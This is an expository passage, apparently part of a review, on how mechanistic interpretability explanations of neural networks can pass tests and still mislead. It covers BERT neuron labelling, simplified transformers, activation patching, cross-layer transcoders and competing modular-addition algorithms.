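Suppose researchers prune 100 random copies on the pronoun task, and three of them yield circuits at least as small as the trained model's. The p-value is then 4/101, or about 0.04. A low value means random networks rarely do as well. Twenty copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05 if none of them matches the trained network.

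The paper applied this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on BERT, a language model from 2018, distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing at every layer. But they weren't significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

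A third experiment, which used probes to predict the location of places from their names in another language model, Pythia-160m, had a more positive result. Using only the vectors that enter the first layer, the probes explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing these vectors through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while passing them through the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the probes did clearly better on the trained model than on the random copies. So the model does add spatial information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

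When several explanations fit equally well, more data or better statistics can't help choose between them. The paper's example is a network with two nodes, A and B, that each copy an input of 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either node is 1, so it always equals the input.

| Proposed circuit | Output when everything else is off | Output when only the circuit is off |
|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | Correct |
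| B | Correct | Correct |
| A and B | Correct | Always 0 |

Pruning would return A or B, depending on where the search started, and preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. An adversary that chooses what to remove doesn't help either, because if A stays on, the output is correct whether B is on or off. The last column does separate the candidates, which is a reason to check, as Gao and colleagues did, that a circuit is necessary as well as sufficient. The paper's own solution is to set one node at a time. If the input is 0 and someone sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but an explanation that contains only B predicts 0. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. The paper then recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, not just the one the method found.

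One objection is that these are faults of particular methods, which better methods will fix. The paper replies that many fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. Another objection is that a network implements one true algorithm, so researchers should try to find it rather than list alternatives. The paper replies that finding it still requires evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

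The paper also acknowledges that beating a random network is a weak test. Drori's rule 2 circuits could pass it, because a trained model that represents gender probably has smaller circuits for the task than a random one. The rule 2 circuits would still misrepresent what the model does when both names are female.

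## Explanations that passed their tests and were wrong

Drori found the faults in the rule 2 circuits by testing them on prompts that had not been used in the pruning. Other researchers have found similar faults in explanations of neurons, attention heads, directions in activation space and multi-step computations. Each explanation had passed a widely used test, but a different test contradicted it.

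### One neuron, three meanings

A common way to interpret a neuron is to look at the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for BERT with several collections of text in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. Among questions on Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the final layer asked about the meaning of a song. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and reported an event. In novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as a business card from a pocket. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and seen no reason to check the others.

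The researchers used 624,712 sentences from four collections: the Quora questions, two samples of Wikipedia and the novels. BERT gives each sentence a special token whose final vector of 768 numbers can represent the whole sentence. Each "neuron" in the study is one of those numbers. Two annotators looked at ten sentences at a time from one collection, without knowing whether these were the ten most activating sentences or ten random ones. The researchers also ranked sentences along random directions, which mix all 768 numbers.

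| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on one neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns were mostly real, since random sentences rarely showed any. But they depended on which collection the sentences came from, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

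Bolukbasi and colleagues identify three causes. The first is that each collection covers only a narrow part of the language. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its vector with high accuracy. The second is that BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to be neighbors and share a topic. Suppose each sentence's vector has only two numbers. Song questions on Quora lie near (5, 8) and cooking questions near (1, 7), while dated events on Wikipedia lie near (5, −6) and sports results near (2, −7). Ranking by the first number puts songs at the top for Quora and dated events at the top for Wikipedia, though a high first number doesn't mean either in general.

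The third cause is the annotators themselves. One reported 23 patterns in 40 sets and another reported 40 patterns in 25.

Some directions kept a meaning across collections. The researchers divided the sentences into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common across the fifths. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four at once, but most trends found in one collection did not hold in all four.

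The result is weaker evidence about neurons in the strict sense, because the 768 numbers are channels of the residual stream, and random directions produced patterns just as often. The researchers checked earlier layers only informally. Their advice to test an interpretation on several datasets still applies to any neuron, because readers cannot tell from a list of top sentences whether a pattern comes from the neuron or from the text.

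### Simplified copies of a transformer

Researchers also explain a network by replacing part of it with something simpler. If the simplified copy gives the same outputs, they treat an explanation of the copy as an explanation of the original. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) checked whether copies that match the original on familiar data also match it on new data.

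Researchers trained small transformers on a formal language of balanced brackets, in which each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opening bracket. The language had 20 types of bracket, and the training sentences nested them up to ten deep. The transformers had two layers with one attention head each. They seemed to work much like a known hand-written algorithm, with the first layer computing how deeply nested each position is and the second using that depth to find the bracket that needs closing.

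Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention, which depends on comparing queries with keys, in three ways:

- They kept only the few directions in which the queries and keys varied most.
- They grouped the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each vector with the center of its cluster.
- They gave all the attention to the single token with the highest score.

The first two methods depend on data, and the researchers fitted them to 1,000 training sentences. The third doesn't.

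With queries and keys cut to four dimensions, the copy still made nearly the same predictions as the original on new sentences whose bracket patterns had occurred in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the copy often disagreed with it. On sentences nested more deeply than any in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. An eight-dimensional copy did poorly on some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled well.

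The third method produced a copy that matched the original on unfamiliar patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting. Someone who studied this copy would overestimate what the original can do, whereas the low-dimensional copy would lead them to underestimate it.

The low-dimensional copies seem to keep coarse information, such as whether a depth is odd or even, and lose finer distinctions. A short example shows why that can go unnoticed. After

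( [ { } ]

the only bracket left to close is the round one, at depth 1. A model that knows only that it needs an odd depth would find the most recent opening bracket at an odd depth, which is the curly one at depth 3, and predict the wrong type. In sentences that never go beyond depth 2, the same model would always be right, because only one odd depth and one even depth exist.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger transformers trained on Java to predict the next character of code. They simplified the queries and keys of one head at a time. The simplified copies agreed with the original more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go, which the models had not seen. The gap was largest for predictions that depend on exact information from earlier in the text. When the model had to repeat a name used earlier, simplifying one head, which appears to copy earlier text, lowered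 agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on an unseen language. More deeply nested Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

The researchers expect that fitting the simplification to more varied data will help in some cases, but it may not be enough. Methods that keep the directions with the most variation drop features that vary little, even if the model relies on them in unusual cases. Comparing the simplification with the model on familiar data won't reveal the loss, because the missing features hardly affect the output there.

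The researchers studied only small models and simplified just one part at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit at once could produce larger errors.

### Patching through an inactive pathway

Stronger evidence comes from changing the network and watching the output. Activation patching runs a model on one input but replaces some of its activations with those from another input. If the output changes to match the second input, the patched part seems to carry the relevant information. Researchers can also patch a single direction within an activation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output in the expected way even when the network doesn't use that direction to carry the information.

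Their smallest example is a network with three hidden neurons. For an input x, the neurons take the values (x, 0, x), and

output = 2 × (second neuron) + (third neuron)

so the output is always x. The third neuron carries the signal. The first neuron varies with the input but is disconnected, because nothing reads it. The second is dormant: it would affect the output, but it is always zero.

The first two neurons form a plane in which nothing useful happens. If the input is −1 and we patch in values from a run with input 1, the third neuron stays at −1.

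| Patched direction | First two neurons afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| First neuron | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Second neuron | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Both neurons in full | (1, 0) | −1 |
| The diagonal, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

Patching the diagonal changes the output exactly as if the input had been 1. The disconnected neuron's activation differs between the two inputs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the dormant neuron. Patching either neuron alone does not change the output.

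Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2, using the indirect object identification task, where the model must name the person mentioned only once. Earlier work had found that information about the order of the two names travels through the residual stream after layer 8, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov's team used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the answer as desired. They trained one direction among the MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream.

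In the table below, 0% means the patch did not change the model's preference for the correct name, and more than 100% means it reversed the preference on average. For the MLP, the "ignored part" of a direction is the part that the next weights map to zero. For the residual stream, it is the part that the three later heads that mainly use the information ignore.

| What was patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
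|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the ignored part, while the residual direction keeps nearly all of its effect. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the correct answer. The researchers also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect than the original MLP direction. An MLP direction can therefore pass the patching test even if the MLP has learned nothing about the task.

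They argue that this should be common, because if one part of a model sends information to a later part through the residual stream, every MLP in between receives it and probably contains a direction of this kind. They found similar directions when they changed GPT-2 XL's answers to factual questions. The same mathematics helps explain the earlier puzzle of why editing a layer's weights can change a fact that the model doesn't seem to store there.

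### The reply and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their main argument is that natural inputs vary in directions that happen not to affect the output of the next weights, so a perfectly good explanation may have a large part with no effect on that output.

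They apply the removal test to the third neuron of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Patching the neuron from 1 to 5 changes the output to 5. Removing the ignored part of its direction and patching only the rest gives 1.8, so 80% of the effect is lost. The test therefore seems to reject the correct answer.

But this figure depends on using the remaining piece at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues' test patches the whole line on which the piece lies, which amounts to stretching the piece to length 1. The output is then 5, so nothing is lost, although a footnote in the reply says that stretching would increase the loss. The misleading diagonal also gives 5 under this test. The toy network outputs a single number, so only one line remains after removing the components that don't affect the output, and both directions reduce to that line. The removal test therefore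 gives the same result for both, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader point even though their 80% figure does not. The test can distinguish more directions in GPT-2, whose MLP writes to 768 channels.

Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of a model often contribute to the same task, so a part that halves the preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. On factual questions, Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it may do no more than return the second answer. This objection does not apply to the names task, which was tested on new names and sentences.

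The two groups largely agree on the measurements but disagree about what the MLP direction means. Wu and colleagues found that patching along trained directions changed about 70% of answers when done in the residual stream after layer 8, and 4% when done in that layer's MLP. In the toy network, patching the opposite diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, changes the output from −1 to −3, so one could say that the plane contains two active signals, +2 and −2, that always cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept this description as possible but find it implausible that so many layers would contain signals that cancel exactly. Wu and colleagues see such structure as a fact about the network that interpretability methods ought to find.

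### How often patches mislead

The diagonal patch produces the activation (0, 1), which never occurs on a real input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common methods, including DAS, often produce activations outside the natural range. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it is a problem if it activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

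To find out how often the second case occurs, Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion weights (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026). The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the researchers knew which patches depended on them. On a task with "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of DAS's successful patches got most of their effect from the planted pathways when those pathways produced unusual activity in individual neurons. Measuring a patched activation's distance from natural ones did not identify these patches, and two common distance measures did worse than guessing on this task.

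Models without planted pathways looked much better. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches relied heavily on neurons outside their usual range. In another model, Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on subject-verb agreement when the researchers kept DAS away from the most obvious directions. They call these patches only candidates, because nobody knows the model's true mechanism.

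However, the low figures do not rule out the problem, because their detector caught 80% to 94% of the planted cases in which individual neurons behaved unusually, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

Training the direction is another source of error. In the GPT-2 table, even the trained residual direction has a larger effect than the whole residual stream that contains it, 140.7% against 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output back, as the opposite diagonal does in the toy network. DAS usually rewards a larger effect, so it favors such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training goal, to match the effect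 the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared.

They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole activation beside that of any trained direction. That comparison would have immediately raised doubts about the MLP direction. Makelov and colleagues recommend working in the residual stream, since every earlier part of the model has to write to it, and checking which parts write to and read from the direction. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) works in the residual stream and chooses subspaces that are as independent as possible, rather than those with the largest effect.

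Another remedy is to penalize unnatural activity in later layers while training the direction. Liu and Chen tried this on GPT-2, and the share of successful patches that relied mainly on planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%. The penalty did not help when they prevented DAS from using the model's real mechanism. Fewer patches succeeded, but at least 92% of the successful ones on the pronoun task still relied on the planted pathways.

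### A replacement model that skips a step

To trace how features affect one another, researchers can make a copy of the model and replace every MLP with a transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer but can write to the output of that layer and every later one. This is meant to avoid counting a feature several times when successive layers build it up together. The 2026 conference paper *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that this design can make a multi-step computation look like a set of single-step computations.

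The researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand, so they knew its computation exactly. It has four inputs, each 1 (true) or −1 (false), and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and the same is true of g and h for the other pair. The sum reaches 2 only if both pairs differ, and i equals 1 only in that case.

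They trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly while using eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of the eight each recognized one of the four inputs for which the answer is true and wrote the answer directly to the second layer's output. This is a lookup table. A formula of the same kind is

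i = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

in which each term equals 1 for one of those four inputs and 0 for the other 15. The original network really does need its second layer: removing the neuron there destroys the answer. Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, kept both steps.

The shortcut describes a different network from the original, even though a single layer could solve this task. The two agree on all 16 training inputs, so tests on those inputs can't detect the difference, but they can disagree on other inputs. If a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the original network gives 1 and the one-step formula gives 0.

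Training favors the shortcut because the penalty applies to active features and nothing in the training rewards keeping the intermediate step. Once a feature in the first layer is active, letting it write to later layers as well adds little to the penalty, whereas activating another feature in a later layer adds the full amount. Some versions also penalize the strength with which a feature writes, but they measure this as the length of one long vector that covers all layers. Writing with strength 1 to each of N layers then counts as √N instead of N, which for 12 layers is about 3.5 instead of 12.

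Real models show signs of the same bias. In cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while ordinary transcoders had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence on the predicted token appeared to come from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder, whereas with ordinary transcoders it built up steadily through the model.

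The two tools also produced different explanations of how Gemma completes a phrase from a standard software license, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the ordinary transcoders' explanation, the model combines memorized text with a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs. That feature fired on 11 of 20 new passages containing such lists and on none of 20 others, and suppressing it made the model predict "selling" instead. The cross-layer transcoder had no such feature, and its circuit looked like pure memorization. Its explanation could still be right about this phrase, since nobody knows Gemma's true computation, but the "selling" result is some evidence that the general feature matters.

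The researchers propose several fixes:

- Charge separately for each layer to which a feature writes, which removes the √N discount.
- Let a feature write only to the next few layers, such as five. It could still skip steps within that range.
- Penalize large differences in the number of active features between layers. This might create false features in layers that do little.
- Reward features that track the activity of real neurons in their layer.

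They considered the first the most promising but had not tested any of them systematically. In an informal trial on Qwen 3 models, separate penalties had little effect on how many features were active in each layer.

### Matching the test to the claim

The evidence for all four explanations supported a narrower claim than the one people drew from it. Joshi and colleagues sort such claims into a three-level "causal ladder." At the first level, observations show that an activation and a behavior occur together. At the second, interventions show that changing the activation changes the behavior, on average, for the prompts tested. The third level concerns what would have happened on one particular input if an activation had been different. Evidence from one level doesn't establish a claim at the next, and an intervention that works on the tested prompts may not have the same effect on new ones.

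The sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT are evidence of the first kind, so they could not show that the neuron does anything with songs. The MLP patch in GPT-2 is evidence of the second kind. It showed that the direction can change the answer, but not that the model normally uses that direction.

Predicting a model's behavior on unfamiliar data is a harder test, because the prediction is made before anyone sees the output. But passing one such test does not guarantee passing another, since the result depends on the data chosen. In the bracket experiment, a version of the model that put all its attention on one token matched the original on unfamiliar patterns and failed only on more deeply nested brackets.

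Even perfect predictions would establish only behavioral faithfulness. Testing the intermediate steps requires changing an intermediate result and checking whether the later steps respond as predicted. For a cross-layer transcoder, this means blocking what one layer passes to the next. The behavior should survive if the layers merely reinforce the same feature, but fail if the second layer needs the first layer's result.

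## Modular addition: one task, several algorithms

Researchers can check every intermediate step only in a small network. The one they have studied most does modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. On a clock face, where p is 12, 10 + 5 gives 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reported that they had fully reverse engineered a transformer that does this. Others have since found steps their explanation left out, and some now dispute part of it.

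### Reading the algorithm from the weights

The network adds two numbers modulo 113. Its input is the two numbers and an equals sign. Each number has its own token, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually gave the right answer for nearly all the others.

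They therefore had the operators, the weights and the network's answer to every possible input, but still didn't know how it added. They found the method using a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. The vectors for the 113 numbers used only six of the 56 possible frequencies to any significant degree, and later parts of the network relied on five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wave of frequency k completes k cycles as the number goes from 0 to 113. Its cosine and sine together place each number on a circle.

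The weights leading from the neurons to the outputs contained the same five frequencies. They read the neurons' activations along ten directions, two for each frequency. Along those directions, the activations closely followed the cosine and sine of the sum of the two numbers' angles. The network had therefore turned separate waves for a and b into waves for a + b, as these identities do:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

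sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Researchers now call this method the clock. With a single frequency of 1, it adds 3 and 5 modulo 7 as follows:

1. Place 3 at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1 degrees on a circle. Their coordinates are (−0.90, 0.43) and (−0.22, −0.97).
2. Add the angles using the two identities. The result is (0.62, 0.78), at 411.4 degrees, which is the same direction as 51.4 degrees.
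3. Score each possible answer c by cos(2π(8 − c)/7) and pick the highest.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The answer 1 gets the full score because 8 and 1 are the same point on the circle.

With 113 numbers on the circle, one frequency barely separates the right answer from its neighbors. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. If the five frequencies count equally, their scores add up to 1.4 for that wrong answer and 5 for the right one.

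Nanda and colleagues confirmed the explanation with ablations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs greatly increased the loss, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines of a single frequency, which raised the already tiny loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. When they removed the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers.

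The explanation also accounted for what researchers call grokking. The network fitted its training pairs early but did badly on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy suddenly jumped. Nanda and colleagues tracked how much the network relied on the five frequencies and found that the clock had developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes. The jump came afterwards, as a training penalty on large weights removed the memorized answers. The gradual change did not show in the network's equations or its accuracy.

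### Averaging instead of adding angles

Later the same year, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) compared two transformers that both learned to add modulo 59 perfectly. One was an ordinary transformer, and the other had constant attention, so each head always weighted the two numbers equally. Constant attention can add the two numbers' vectors but can't do the multiplication that the clock algorithm requires.

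Zhong and colleagues concluded that the second network used a different method, which they called the pizza. Like the clock method, it places the numbers on circles, but it then averages the two points. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the average is (−0.56, −0.27), which lies inside the circle at 205.7 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 411.4 degrees, the same direction that the clock method produces.

The doubling is necessary because pairs with the same answer can have averages on opposite sides of the center. For example, the average for 0 + 1 lies at 25.7 degrees, opposite the average for 3 + 5, and doubling either angle gives 51.4 degrees. The averages for each answer lie along a line through the center, and the regions around these lines look like pizza slices. A network can approximately double an angle using absolute values, which two ReLUs can compute, as in the one-line network with weights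 1 and −1.

The average has length |cos(π(a − b)/p)|, and the pizza's scores are the clock's scores multiplied by this length. The strength of the signal therefore depends on the pair, as these four sums with the answer 1 show:

| Sum modulo 7 | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.22 |

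The right answer always ranks first, but for 2 + 6 its lead is so small that a little noise could put a wrong answer first. A network can reduce this problem by using several circles with different frequencies.

The constant-attention network's outputs depended on a − b in this way, but the ordinary network's did not. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the constant-attention network's circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its outputs, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Its accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for certain differences between a and b.

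To find out what decides which method a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks that mixed ordinary and constant attention in different proportions. Networks with mostly constant attention learned the pizza method, and those with mostly ordinary attention learned the clock method, with a sharp transition between the two. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the clock method. The researchers attribute this to extra width helping the linear layers more than it helps attention. Some networks seemed to combine the two methods.

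Many of the networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task passed a strict test for placing the numbers on circles, and only 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers did. Zhong and colleagues left the other methods for later study.

### How different the two methods are

Both explanations described what entered and left the MLP without saying how its neurons did the work in between. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled this gap for networks with constant attention. Each neuron responds most strongly to an average in one particular direction, at some angle φ, and its effect on the outputs follows a wave shifted by twice that angle. Adding up the neurons' contributions approximates an integral:

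∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − t)

Here s is half the sum of the two numbers' angles, t is the angle of a candidate answer, and φ runs once around the circle. The 2s on the right-hand side is therefore the sum of the two numbers' angles. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under the curve, and the rectangles' areas add up to an estimate of the integral. In the most closely studied network, this sum differed from the exact integral by 3% to 5%.

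Yip and colleagues also found that the clock formula fitted the full outputs of this "pizza" network better than the pizza formula did, explaining 98% of the variation instead of 86%. The reason is that most neurons also respond weakly to a wave of twice their main frequency. This adds a correction, the clock score multiplied by −cos(2π(a − b)/p), which is largest where the pizza's signal is weakest:

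| Sum modulo 7 | Pizza alone | Correction | Pizza plus 0.4 × correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.60 |
| 0 + 1 | 0.90 | −0.62 | 0.65 |
| 3 + 5 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 2 + 6 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

The weight of 0.4 is only for illustration, but it shows how a pizza network can produce nearly constant signals, as a clock network does. Zhong and colleagues had noticed circles that produce the same correction, but believed the circles had little effect on the final predictions.

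In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued that the two methods are versions of one abstract algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 must be 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14. If it also leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8.

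The number 113 is prime, so it can't be split up this way, but a frequency can still group numbers approximately. Frequency 14 barely distinguishes numbers that are 8 apart, so a neuron with that frequency fires on a group of them. Other frequencies group the numbers differently, and only the right answer fits them all. McCracken and colleagues found such neurons in networks with and without attention, with up to four layers. They also proved that the number of frequencies needed for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of p, and the trained networks roughly followed this rule.

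This doesn't contradict Zhong and colleagues, because McCracken and colleagues describe their algorithm as a template that either the clock or the pizza algorithm can implement, just as two programs can run the same search with different data structures.

Some of the same researchers went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), arguing that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise in practice. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' clock and pizza networks and examined the neurons' inputs before the ReLU. If attention had already added the angles, the inputs at one frequency would lie on the rim of a circle. In both networks they filled a disc, as averages do. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave nearly the same result with either kind of attention.

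If this is right, the ReLU neurons do the multiplication that Zhong and colleagues had attributed to attention. The two original networks still differ in how strongly their outputs depend on a − b, but they are poor evidence that similar networks learn entirely different algorithms. A clearer difference appeared in networks that receive the two numbers' vectors side by side instead of added together. Their neurons keep the two angles separate, which produces a torus (the surface of a ring) instead of a disc, though Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that the disc is a flattened torus. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (October 2026) still presents the original network as a clock.

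Whether a network appears to use a simple algorithm can also depend on how we label its inputs. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studied a transformer trained on modular multiplication, where earlier work had found all frequencies in use and no clear pattern. Relabeling each number by its exponent as a power of a fixed number reveals a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents, which a clock can do.

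### Turning explanations into proofs

Tests of an explanation often cover only a sample of inputs, so an explanation that passes them may still fail on other inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposed using an explanation to prove that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy over all inputs. Running the network on every input also proves this, and is easy for modular addition, but a language model has far too many possible inputs. A correct explanation should allow a shorter proof because it shows which calculations can be skipped.

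According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), this gives a way to grade explanations. A more accurate explanation should bring the guaranteed accuracy closer to the true one, and a simpler explanation should take less computation to check.

The 2024 study tested this on small attention-only transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Better understanding led to shorter proofs. The main obstacle was the small errors that no explanation accounted for, because a proof has to assume they all push in the same harmful direction. If 100 such errors each add or subtract 0.01, their total is typically about 0.1 in size, but the proof has to allow for a total of 1.

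Yip and colleagues faced the same problem when they used the integral to bound the MLP's error without running it on every pair of numbers. They could guarantee an error of at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, while the true error was 3% to 5%. The bound is loose, but they could not have derived it from the weights alone without some correct understanding of what the neurons do. The bound also doesn't apply to every network, because the explanation requires each neuron's input and output frequencies to match, and they always did in only 100 of the 151 networks they trained.

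Proofs can also show where an explanation is incomplete. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) examined networks trained on a wider family of tasks that includes combining permutations. Two earlier studies that claimed to understand such networks had missed much of their internal structure. A new explanation gave useful guarantees for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks without useful guarantees did not fit the explanation.

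### Whether a network has only one explanation

The dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms rests on the assumption that better evidence will identify one correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough that they could list its possible explanations. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

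They first searched for circuits that still computed XOR when the rest of the network was removed, and found 85. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. On average, 536 complete sets of labels fitted each circuit. Next they worked in the other direction, starting from two possible algorithms and looking for places in the network where changing the activations had the effect expected under that algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

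As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations, counted as labeled circuits, rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Some of this ambiguity comes from requiring every neuron to be described as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, giving 0, 1 or 2. Someone who counts 1 and 2 as "on" will call it OR, and someone who counts only 2 will call it AND. Describing it as a sum avoids the choice. But allowing such descriptions would not remove the 85 circuits, which involve different parts of the network. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that preferring the smallest circuit is enough to resolve the ambiguity,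 because one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation.

If a network can have many explanations, researchers need a way to tell when two of them are equivalent. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two explanations equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They estimate equivalence from samples because nobody can check every network. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task, then measure how similar the networks' internal activations are. If two networks work the same way, the second should resemble the first about as closely as the first network's own variants do. The score is near 1 if the networks can't be told apart and near 0 if they always can.

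Sun and Toneva tested the score on transformers they had programmed by hand to check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the programs sorted the numbers and two counted them. Networks running the same program scored high. Different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with each other but only 0.01 with the counting programs, so the score also reflected how closely the methods were related. Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect object identification task. Pairs within a family averaged 0.73 for one family and 0.92 for the other, while pairs from different families averaged 0.13. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. But using the method requires knowing which parts don't matter, and for these models Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits for that, so mistakes in those circuits could affect the scores.

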